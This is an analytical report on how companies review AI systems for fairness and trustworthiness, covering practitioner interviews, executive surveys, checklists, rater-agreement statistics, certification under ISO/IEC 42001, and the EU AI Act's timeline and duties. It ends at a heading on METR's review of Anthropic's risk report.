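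A short deadline can change a test's result as well as its depth. If the job-ranking team has three days to check for bias, it will probably use the employers' old interview records to decide who was qualified, because asking recruiters to reread 5,000 applications could take weeks. The system passes under the employers' definition but fails under the recruiters', so the deadline could lead to a pass even if nobody on the team wanted one.

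The figure of 120 counts papers rather than companies, so a paper in which two people complained about deadlines counts as much as one that documents the problem throughout a firm. It also looks like a rough estimate, because Deng and colleagues give the same figure, more than 120, for papers that found a lack of expertise and training. But practitioners have made this complaint to many different research groups, from the earliest studies to the latest. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners again describe workplaces that put speed, scale and measurable performance ahead of ethical reflection.

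Start-ups seem to find these reviews hardest. Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that people in small companies saw the value of checking for bias and explaining their models, but had little capacity for either while the business was struggling to survive. Most of what outsiders know about company reviews comes from firms such as Google and Microsoft, which can afford dedicated staff.

A smaller study shows what the pressure looks like from other desks. For McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, 15 people in Ireland and the United Kingdom gave structured interviews of about an hour each. They worked in areas such as data analysis, cybersecurity, customer support and marketing, at companies with anything from a few dozen to more than 100,000 employees. The researchers list who raised which concern, so a reader can count them:

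| Concern | Participants who raised it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Companies rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks | 13 |
| Companies have to trust blindly that their suppliers comply with the rules | 10 |
| It is unclear who is responsible for what | 10 |
| There are too few tools for assessing AI | 8 |
| Companies lack the time or resources to test for bias and reduce it | 6 |
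| Auditors are under financial pressure to sign off | 2 |

The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and interviewed no machine learning engineers, so some participants may not have known what tests their companies run. Their view on suppliers is more informative, because people in security and support deal with purchased software every day. It also fits the AstraZeneca audit, where an employee could not say how a supplier had trained its system.

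Most research of this kind is also biased towards "champions", people who already want to do responsible AI work, as *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out. Champions notice refusals and have a reason to stress how few resources they get, so their accounts may exaggerate the obstacles. But a company with a champion at least has someone who raises the subject, and the situation may be worse in teams where nobody would volunteer for such an interview.

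Champions have learned to persuade managers by pointing to the company's reputation, to customers who have asked for explanations and, above all, to the law. Deng and colleagues report that expected regulation can lead companies to write policies and hire staff before anyone enforces it. Arguments about profit justify only as much work as is profitable. Hadley and colleagues (2024) describe companies that adopted ethical practices only where these suited the business. With such arguments, the job-ranking company could easily justify a test that its customers ask for, but it would struggle to justify an appeals process for rejected applicants, because they aren't paying customers.

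### Checklists and fairness metrics in use

Companies have tried to make up for the shortage of time and expertise with tools anyone on a team can use, and checklists are the simplest. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners over several rounds. They found that fairness work was mostly improvised and depended on individual advocates. A checklist could give those advocates something official to point to, but only if it suited the way the team already worked. The researchers warned that people might otherwise misuse it.

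Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* came out of this work and is meant as a starting point for teams to adapt. It includes a reminder that people belong to overlapping groups, so a team that looks at each group separately can miss harm to, for example, women over 50.

*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examined how practitioners fit a general checklist to their own product. Deng and colleagues report that data scientists and product managers reworked the items and built them into their existing tools, whereas in earlier studies such checklists had rarely become part of daily work. This is encouraging, because someone who rewrites a question has to think about what it means for the product. But all four researchers in the later study worked at Microsoft, and neither study measured whether the checklist made any system fairer.

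Software that calculates fairness metrics has spread too, and it is easier to misuse. Agathe Balayn, another co-author of the review, led a 2023 study of these toolkits. Many of the practitioners she studied ran every metric a toolkit offered without knowing what the metrics meant or which ones suited their case. They then picked some of the metrics and used them to argue that the model was fair.

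In the earlier example of groups A and B, a team that ran all four metrics could truthfully report perfect equality on two of them and leave out the two on which the groups differed widely. The team might not even notice that it had made an ethical choice, and a reviewer who saw only the two good results would have no reason to ask about the others.

Other mistakes come from plausible but wrong ideas about how bias works. In a 2022 study by Deng and colleagues, some participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column for sex. In the job-ranking system, this would do little as long as the model still marked people down for career gaps, which are more common among women. If the company also deleted the column from its records, it would no longer be able to test for the bias. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with tools that explain a model's results. Data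 scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away behaviour that should have made them suspicious.

These findings deserve more weight than most self-reports, because people rarely invent mistakes that make them look incompetent. They also suggest that a team may truthfully state in a self-assessment that it tested for bias with an established toolkit, even if nobody on the team could explain the result. Deng and colleagues report that technical staff often struggle to explain test results to managers and lawyers, who in turn struggle to turn policies into instructions that engineers can follow.

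### What executives report

Interviews show how particular teams do the work. Researchers need surveys with larger samples to estimate how many companies have principles, a review process or someone in charge. The figures depend heavily on who was surveyed and how the questions were worded.

Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, surveyed senior executives at 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. Each organisation had annual revenue of at least $500 million and either saw specific risks in its use of AI or thought AI regulation might apply to it within five years. Three of the seven researchers were at Stanford University and four at the consultancy Accenture. An outside firm recruited the executives and rewarded them for taking part.

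The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes figures from a newer survey that the institute ran with the consultancy McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), people who work on AI governance, risk or investment answered for about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. None of the organisations were in China. PwC (2025), another consultancy, asked 310 business leaders in the United States how far their own programmes had progressed. Board Agenda (2025) reports a figure from a broader McKinsey survey of 1,491 people in 101 countries.

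| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | "Dedicated RAI roles and structures" in place | 51.8% have a team from several disciplines, 45.5% an AI ethics board or equivalent, 25.2% a dedicated top executive |
| Stanford HAI | Effects of responsible AI policies, with "have not implemented" as one possible answer | 11% have no policies, down from 24% in the previous round |
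| Stanford HAI | The function with primary responsibility for AI governance | 21% information security, 17% roles created for AI governance, 5% no function |
| PwC | The stage the company's programme has reached | 61% in the two most advanced of four stages |
| Board Agenda | Who oversees AI governance | 28% of those whose organisations use AI name the chief executive |

Nearly all of these large companies say that some part of the business is responsible for AI, but far fewer have made it someone's only job. A security department put in charge of AI may be good at preventing data leaks but have little idea how to respond to a ratio of 0.86 between women and men.

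The most striking change is the fall from 24 to 11 percent in companies without policies, but this figure comes from a question about what the policies had achieved, and respondents were not asked directly whether their company had one. The samples also differed. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes more than 750 respondents in the previous round. A drop of 13 points is too large to be chance if both samples were random, though some of it could come from a change in who answered. The share with dedicated AI governance roles rose only from 14 to 17 percent, which could easily be chance with samples of this size. Stanford HAI describes this in its highlights as 17 percent growth, apparently mistaking the new level for the increase.

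Having a policy also doesn't mean that a company acts on every risk. The share of respondents who consider equity and fairness a relevant risk fell from 34 to 30 percent between the two rounds, and the share actively reducing that risk fell from 29 to 22 percent. Efforts against inaccuracy and cyberattacks increased. Reviewers may therefore find that fewer of these companies test for fairness than before, even though more of them have a policy.

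There is less evidence on review processes. The closest question Reuel and colleagues asked was how companies reduce risks while developing AI. The second-highest answer combined "clear stage gates, testing/evaluation procedures and multidisciplinary reviews" with a comprehensive set of techniques, so a company with thorough reviews but few techniques would not know which answer to choose. The researchers did not ask whether a review had ever stopped or changed a system.

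Reuel and colleagues combined the answers into two scores from 0 to 100, one for a company's organisation, such as its governance and training, and one for the measures it applies to its AI systems. Nine percent of companies reached the top level for organisation but only 0.8 percent for measures, and none reached it for both. The researchers conclude that companies plan more than they carry out.

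The researchers are probably right, but their scoring exaggerates the gap. A company gets 25, 50 or 75 points for partial progress on organisation, but for measures it gets 100 points for each one fully in operation and nothing for the rest. A company that was rolling out every relevant measure but had none fully in operation would be at the fourth of five levels on each. It would score zero for measures, although the rule used for organisation would give it 75 points.

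Maturity scores from different surveys are also hard to compare. In the newer survey, the average company scored 2.3 on McKinsey's scale of four, where 2 means it is still integrating its practices, whereas most of PwC's respondents put themselves near the top. McKinsey also reports that companies with the clearest ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6, while those with no owner averaged 1.8. That difference may be partly true by definition, because governance is part of the score.

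Accenture, McKinsey and PwC all sell advice on governing AI, so they benefit from reporting that companies are making progress but still need help. That doesn't make their figures wrong. Outsiders' counts based on company disclosures don't depend on executives' opinions of their own programmes. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which covers almost 3,000 companies, also found governance uneven.

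### Why executives sound more confident than staff

Only 13.4 percent of the executives whom Reuel and colleagues surveyed said that their organisation sees responsible AI as slowing innovation and time to market. Almost half chose to describe it as a strategic tool for revenue growth. In more than 120 papers, staff describe it as work that gives way when it might delay a product. These accounts can both be true, because if companies usually put deadlines first, responsible AI will not slow many launches and executives will notice little conflict.

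The two groups also explain the obstacles differently. In the survey that Stanford HAI reports, 59 percent of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle, 48 percent named limited resources and only 14 percent named a lack of support from executives. Many respondents make decisions about AI governance or investment themselves, and they can more comfortably say that staff need training than that they have failed to support staff. But they also decide how much training to pay for, so the gaps in training and resources are partly due to a lack of executive support.

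Surveys of executives can make companies look better than they are, for several reasons. Respondents describe programmes they are responsible for, and they know which answer sounds better. Companies with nothing to show are less likely to take part. An executive may also believe that a policy applies everywhere because it is on the company's intranet. At AstraZeneca, staff in some parts of the company had not heard of the compliance document when the auditors arrived, and a survey of its executives would probably not have revealed that. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge most of these biases. They kept their survey anonymous and reversed the direction of some questions to catch careless or overly agreeable answers, but these measures cannot correct an executive's honest mistake about what happens several levels below them.

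Answers about effects are the least reliable. A quarter of respondents told McKinsey that responsible AI policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, up from 17 percent in the previous round. Yet the share of organisations that reported any incident stayed at 8 percent. Some policies may well have prevented incidents, but respondents can hardly count incidents that never happened. Among organisations with incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent, but this group included only about 40 organisations (8 percent of 500).

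### Whether reviews turn into form-filling

Staff often worry that reviews will become form-filling, where people complete a review to show that they have done it and their answers don't affect the product. Practitioners in several studies, including the early work on checklists and Vaast's interviews, feared that a shortage of time and people would turn their process into a "check-the-box" exercise. Other studies found that documentation had already become a compliance task, and that some companies used fairness tools mainly for public relations.

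The evidence from hiring is especially relevant to the job-ranking company. Deng and colleagues looked at studies of human resources, finance and healthcare, where anti-discrimination or privacy laws already apply. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement, but seldom gave the job to people who knew how to do it. Staff who must report on fairness without knowing how to test for it will almost certainly just fill in the form.

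The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to laws against discrimination by setting up departments and procedures, which courts came to accept as evidence of good faith even where the underlying practices had hardly changed. Ari Waldman later described the same pattern in companies' privacy work. Deng and colleagues think it may already be starting in responsible AI, as more companies set up committees and review procedures.

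There is also evidence that forms and guidelines can make people think. Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found practitioners who said Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a set of guidelines for product teams, had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. Voria and colleagues (2024) found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where their companies helped them learn the tools. The teams that rewrote Microsoft's checklist for their own products did more than complete it. Teams that collect users' reports of failures also have information that a form filled in before launch could not provide.

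Making documentation part of employees' performance targets could help or backfire. It gives people time for a task that used to compete with their main work, and researchers found that it kept them documenting. But if the target counts completed documents, the quickest way to meet it is to copy the previous one. McKinsey is more optimistic and says that companies increasingly see trust in AI as good for business rather than as a compliance exercise. Its main evidence is that respondents reported benefits from their policies more often than drawbacks, which doesn't show how employees complete the documentation.

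Form-filling seems to be common, though how common is unknown. This inference rests mainly on the many studies that describe the conditions that produce it, such as short deadlines, untrained staff and reviews just before launch. Most of the direct evidence is what people fear or have noticed in their own teams, and a researcher who only interviews them cannot check whether an answer on a form led to a change.

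Records could show better than opinions whether reviews lead to changes. If the job-ranking team's forms show that the engineers retrained the system after a poor result and that the next test went better, someone acted on the result. If 50 teams submit nearly identical paragraphs about fairness and none of their products change, the teams are probably completing the form only as a formality. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found.

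## Experiments on whether reviews change decisions and whether reviewers agree

Interviews show what staff think a review achieves, but testing whether it changes decisions requires comparing people who went through it with similar people who did not. Such experiments are rare, making up only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. They do not name the two, but one is probably Karen Boyd's study of dataset documentation, which they cite and which has this design. An earlier experiment on codes of ethics is also relevant, though it would not have met their criteria because it concerns software in general.

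One experiment tested whether principles affect developers' choices, and the other tested whether facts about a dataset help engineers see problems. Neither tested a company's review from start to finish.

### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects decisions among 63 students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the rest that its culture was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the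 full text. For each of 11 situations, participants then chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software kept a diesel car's emissions within the limits only during official tests. Among the professionals, 43 percent of those who saw the code and 38 percent of the others were willing to write such software. Among the students, the figures were 17 and 21 percent. The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for either group.

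The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a single comparison would miss a true difference of 15 percentage points about two times in three. The largest gap was on a question about intellectual property, where 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50 percent of the others. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance among 22 comparisons.

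The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and others that found no effect.

In the same study, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards. None of them had agreed to write the test-evading software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so these students may have cared more about ethics. Still, the result is a reason to try giving product teams accounts of past cases, such as those in Google's library, along with the principles.

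### Documentation that describes the data

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked engineers to think aloud while they worked with unfamiliar training data for facial recognition. Some also had a datasheet describing the data's origin, contents and uses. Those with datasheets noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without.

Boyd distinguishes recognising an issue, working out what it involves and judging what to do about it. Engineers also used the datasheets extensively to work out what an issue involved. At the job-ranking company, a datasheet might state that "qualified" means an employer once invited the applicant to an interview. An engineer who read this would have reason to ask whether those employers had overlooked good female applicants.

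The experiment is better evidence for documentation than the opinions of people who like it. But an engineer who notices a problem may not have the time or authority to fix it before a launch deadline. The engineers in the experiment also received a finished datasheet, whereas a company's staff have to write their own.

The two experiments measured different things, so they do not show that specific facts work better than general principles. The ACM study described each dilemma and offered two responses, so it could not test whether the code helps people notice a problem. A fairer comparison would give some engineers a code and others a datasheet, and have all of them examine the same data.

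### Testing forms and review tools

Researchers have designed many newer aids for reviews. Deng and colleagues count 19 papers that propose an aid for a particular use or stage of development. Bogucka and colleagues (2024) designed an impact assessment form with developers and compliance specialists, and users praised it for being practical and matching the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with ten practitioners on Farsight, a tool that helps people think of possible harms while they build a prototype with a language model.

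Praise for a form suggests that people would be willing to use it, which matters because many forms go unread, but it does not show that the form would change what they build. Deng and colleagues add that researchers often evaluate such tools without the deadlines and budgets of real development, and call for more field tests.

A large company could run such a test fairly easily. It could take 200 planned products of similar risk and randomly assign half of them a reviewer at the design stage and the other half a reviewer shortly before launch, so that every product is reviewed. Testers who do not know which group a product belongs to would then look for serious flaws in the finished versions. If early reviews cut the share of products with such a flaw from 30 to 15 percent, a trial of this size would probably detect the difference. Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative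 AI in a year, so a large company should be able to find enough products.

### Why 90 percent agreement can mean little

A verdict should depend on the product and not on who happened to review it. The simplest way to check this is to have two assessors judge the same systems separately. Suppose they judge 100 systems:

| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor passes | 88 | 5 |
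| First assessor fails | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 systems, which sounds excellent. But each of them passes 93 percent of everything, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here *p*ₑ = 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

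The table also gives the company reason to worry, because both assessors failed only two of the 12 systems that at least one of them failed. If the second assessor had passed every system, agreement with the first would have risen to 93 percent, while kappa would have fallen to zero.

But kappa depends on how common failures are. If the assessors had both passed 45 systems, both failed 45 and disagreed on the same ten, they would again agree on 90 percent, but kappa would be 0.80. A low kappa can therefore partly reflect how rare failures are. Publishing the whole table avoids this problem because readers can see how often the assessors agreed on a failure.

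It is easier for a reviewer to repeat its own scores than to agree with other reviewers. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes that an AI model help human experts by scoring whether another model's advice follows the relevant policy and rests on good evidence. In a small trial, the AI judge gave the same scores in two runs. A judge that approved everything would also do this, so the result does not show that the AI judge would agree with a competent person. Tempest-Walters leaves the judge's reliability at scale to later tests.

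### Three studies of agreement from 2026

In the first study, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors used security documentation to score 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, on a scale from 0 to 3. They could use only listed files as evidence. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60 percent) and differed by more than one level only once. Kappa was 0.41, or 0.73 with *quadratic weights*, which count a one-level difference as much less serious than a three-level one.

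Small differences can still change a verdict. If a company required at least level 2 on every control, these two assessors would have reached opposite conclusions on five of the 30. They mostly disagreed where a project's documents described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but no file proved that anyone enforced it. Huang and colleagues had both assessors recheck these cases and kept the lower score if the evidence remained unclear. Their framework then calculates the risks by fixed rules, so the same scores always give the same result, but the rules do not resolve disagreements between assessors over the scores.

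In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement when raters used a fixed rubric for threats to a payment system for AI agents. Eight people from universities and industry each rated 15 of 25 threats on 21 technical questions, and a formula turned each set of answers into a severity band. In 111 of 120 cases (92.5 percent), the band matched the one from an original rater's answers.

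The formula may have hidden some disagreement, because two people can answer several of the 21 questions differently and still end up in the same band. The original rater could also have been wrong. Measured agreement on the severity bands also varied between two statistics that correct for chance. Gwet's AC2 was 0.98, while Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a 95 percent interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

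In the third study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which estimates the share of variation in ratings due to differences between the answers rather than to the raters or error. It was 0.27 across all eight qualities, well below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum acceptable value.

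The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide, self-harm and psychosis, where a wrong verdict could do the most damage. Averaging all three raters' scores raised the reliability to 0.53, but an average can hide why raters disagree. One of the eight qualities they rated was whether the AI made its limits clear. In 96 percent of the cases where one psychiatrist gave an answer a 4 for this, another gave it a 2.

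Interviews showed why the psychiatrists' scores differed. The stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the AI explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the AI did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, so an average score of 3 would have represented neither view.

### Whether values explain the disagreement

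These results seem to support a common idea, that assessors agree about facts and disagree about values. The security raters mostly agreed, and the psychiatrists, who had to judge what an AI ought to say to a suicidal person, did not. But the headline figures are not on the same scale:

| Study | Raters | Headline result | Most comparable statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviv and colleagues | 8 | 92.5% matched the reference band | 0.80 (Krippendorff's alpha, quadratic weights) |
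| Huang and colleagues | 2 | 60% exact agreement | 0.73 (kappa, quadratic weights) |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 | 0.27 pooled reliability | 0.27 (intraclass correlation) |

The two security studies look similar in the last column, although their headline results differ by more than 30 points. The intraclass correlation is mathematically close to kappa with quadratic weights, so the gap between security and mental health is probably real, but its cause is still unclear. The security assessors could check files or answer narrow technical questions, while the psychiatrists had to judge a short text without knowing anything more about the person who would read it. The studies also used different scales, and each had few raters. Any of these factors could have lowered agreement even if the raters did not disagree about values.

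Comparing the eight qualities within the mental health study avoids most of these problems, because the same people rated the same answers. Agreement was lowest, at 0.09, on whether the AI made its limits clear, a judgment that depends heavily on what the rater thinks an AI should do. It was highest, at 0.30, on active listening, which raters can partly check by looking for a paraphrase of what the user wrote.

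Agreement was low even on some factual questions. It was 0.20 on whether an answer was correct according to clinical evidence, the same as for empathy, and only 0.16 on the likelihood of harm. Perhaps people also disagree about facts they cannot observe directly.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement would not remove the disagreement, because it comes from different clinical philosophies. For the AI's limits, this is only partly right. The psychiatrists would almost certainly have agreed if the rubric had asked whether the answer states that it comes from an AI. But whoever wrote that question, rather than the reviewers, would have had to settle the dispute by deciding that such a statement is necessary. Likewise, when the job-ranking company replaces "Is the ranking fair?" with a threshold of nine tenths, whoever sets the threshold decides what counts as fair.

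A proper test would keep the reviewers, the systems and the answer scale the same and change only the question. For example, ten reviewers could examine 60 hiring systems and answer yes or no to three questions: whether a rejected applicant can find an address for appeals, whether a test appeal received a reply within a week, and whether the appeals process is adequate. If agreement were lower only on the last question, the reviewers could explain what they meant by "adequate", settle on a definition and answer again. If agreement stayed low, the cause would more likely be how they read the evidence.

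## Outside audits, ratings, certificates and legal duties

Almost all the reviewers described so far worked for the company whose system they judged or were invited by it. A company that wants to offer customers more than its own word can follow a public framework, pay for a certificate or let outsiders publish their opinion of it. The European Union is also making some checks compulsory. Few of these checks involve running the AI system, so a buyer who hears that a product has passed an audit should find out what the auditor examined.

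### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Companies use it voluntarily. It divides their work into four functions:

- *Govern*: the company sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what.
- *Map*: staff describe what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
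- *Measure*: they test the system and track the risks they have found.
- *Manage*: they decide which risks to reduce and whether to go ahead.

NIST divides these functions into 72 outcomes. One is that the company has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. The job-ranking company could meet this outcome with a ratio of 0.86 or 0.5, since NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. NIST doesn't audit companies or certify them under the framework, so a company that claims to follow it has usually assessed itself. The framework has been more useful as a shared vocabulary. Microsoft's account of Copilot Cowork, for example, covers mapping, measuring and managing in that order.

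### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Organisations can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself regularly and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. A certification body audits the organisation before issuing the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

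The certificate confirms that the management system met the standard when the auditors examined it, not that any particular product is fair, accurate or safe. At the job-ranking company, the auditors would check whether staff had assessed the effects on applicants and followed their own procedure for setting a threshold. They would not normally calculate the ratio between women and men, just as the AstraZeneca auditors examined no datasets or outputs. A company with modest aims and excellent records could pass more easily than a more ambitious company with poor records.

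The certificate also covers only the part of the business named in its scope. Amazon's cloud division obtained one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models, and Textract, which reads documents. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, obtained one in January 2025. Microsoft holds one that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Google has one for its cloud business. A customer who wants to rely on a certificate should ask for its scope and the list of controls the company left out.

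ISO/IEC 42005, a companion standard from 2025, gives guidance on impact assessment, the part of 42001 that most resembles a trustworthiness review. It explains when to assess an AI system's impact, whom to involve and what to write down, including intended uses, foreseeable misuse, and the benefits and harms to each group of people. Nobody can be certified against it because it sets no requirements. Microsoft's impact assessment form covers many of the same topics.

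### The reviews that the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which *capAI* anticipated when the Act was still a draft, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts Annex III systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. Scoring applicants on their personal histories almost certainly counts as profiling, so the job-ranking company is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

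Three of the duties resemble parts of a trustworthiness review:

| Duty | Who must carry it out | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life, and testing it |
| Conformity assessment | The provider, in some cases with an outside body | Checking before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements, for example on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy |
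| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Some *deployers*, the organisations that use the system | Describing before first use who could suffer harm, how people will supervise the system and how complaints will work |

Under the risk management duty, providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The job-ranking company would therefore have to choose its measure and its nine-tenths threshold before seeing the results, as *capAI* recommended. The Act does not set the threshold. It also helps with the dilemma about ethnic origin by allowing providers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards.

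The provider of a hiring system carries out the conformity assessment alone. It checks its own documentation, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, where other laws already require them. For the job-ranking company, this is a self-assessment like ALTAI, but it is legally enforceable. Authorities can demand the documents and fine a provider that breaches its duties up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

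The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that used the job-ranking system to hire thousands of cashiers would be exempt, even though a town council that used the same software to hire clerks would have to do an assessment.

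The supermarket would still have to tell applicants that it uses such a system, and a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation of the part the system played in the decision. On this point the law protects applicants better than ALTAI does.

### The postponement and the missing standards

The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for the rules on Annex III uses. The EU moved it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), announced Parliament's approval in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's at the end of that month. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline by its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives these dates:

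| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models; most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, except those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus; a transparency duty for some content generators already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
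| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, the job-ranking company is therefore still a year away from its main duties. It may have longer, because a system already on the market before the rules apply generally falls under them only if its design changes significantly.

One reason for the delay was the lack of *harmonised standards*, European technical standards that spell out how to meet a law. A system that conforms to harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a new one in August 2025.

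The first standard, which covers quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. The earliest official help therefore concerns a company's procedures rather than topics such as how to measure bias. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace the missing standards, because it brings no presumption of compliance with the Act.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changed little except the dates. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* also covers the package's simpler duties for smaller organisations and its ban on AI that makes intimate deepfakes without consent. The delay is easy to defend from the company's side, because without it the company could have based its documentation on one interpretation of the requirements and later found a different one in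 the standards. But applicants have to wait 16 more months for an explanation.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use an automated tool to screen job candidates to have it audited every year by an independent auditor, who compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results. This audit is much closer to the job-ranking criterion than anything in a 42001 audit, although the city sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates.

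Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for the summaries on the websites of 391 employers and found 18. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posts no summary has no such tool or has decided, without saying so, that the law doesn't apply.

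### Ratings of what companies disclose

Raters can work without a company's permission if they use only what it publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores makers of large AI models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

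The average had been 58 in 2024. It fell partly because the researchers revised the indicators, which made the test harder, and added companies they had not scored before. IBM's score of 95 means that outsiders can find out a great deal about its model, but a company can earn the same point for publishing a bad test result as a good one.

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit, covers more companies in less depth. It reads the public documents of 200 large technology companies and checks, among other things, whether they have published AI principles. Fewer than half had done so in its recent rounds, and investors use the results to press the companies that have not. The test is easy to pass, since publishing principles takes little work, but the results contradict the impression from surveys that nearly every large company has a programme.

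The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety. In December 2025 the highest grade was a C+, and Anthropic was among the companies that got it, although it was well behind IBM on the transparency index. Experts can judge the quality of a safety plan, which a yes-or-no indicator cannot measure, but reviewers often disagree in such judgements.

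Companies can also answer a common set of questions through a voluntary reporting framework hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The framework grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and is now in its second version. It is open to developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI, who report how they classify risks, how they test systems before release and whether they use outside experts.

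The answers can be informative. For example, Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains that product teams generally do their own manual red teaming, unless the product counts as high-risk, in which case Microsoft's central AI Red Team does it. The risk classification therefore determines whether people with no stake in the launch do this testing.

In answering the form's question about whether it uses risk metrics and with what caveats, Microsoft warns that many benchmarks "fail to translate well to real-world settings" but gives no result for any product. Common questions make it easier to compare what companies say they do, but readers still have to trust that the answers are true.

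### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

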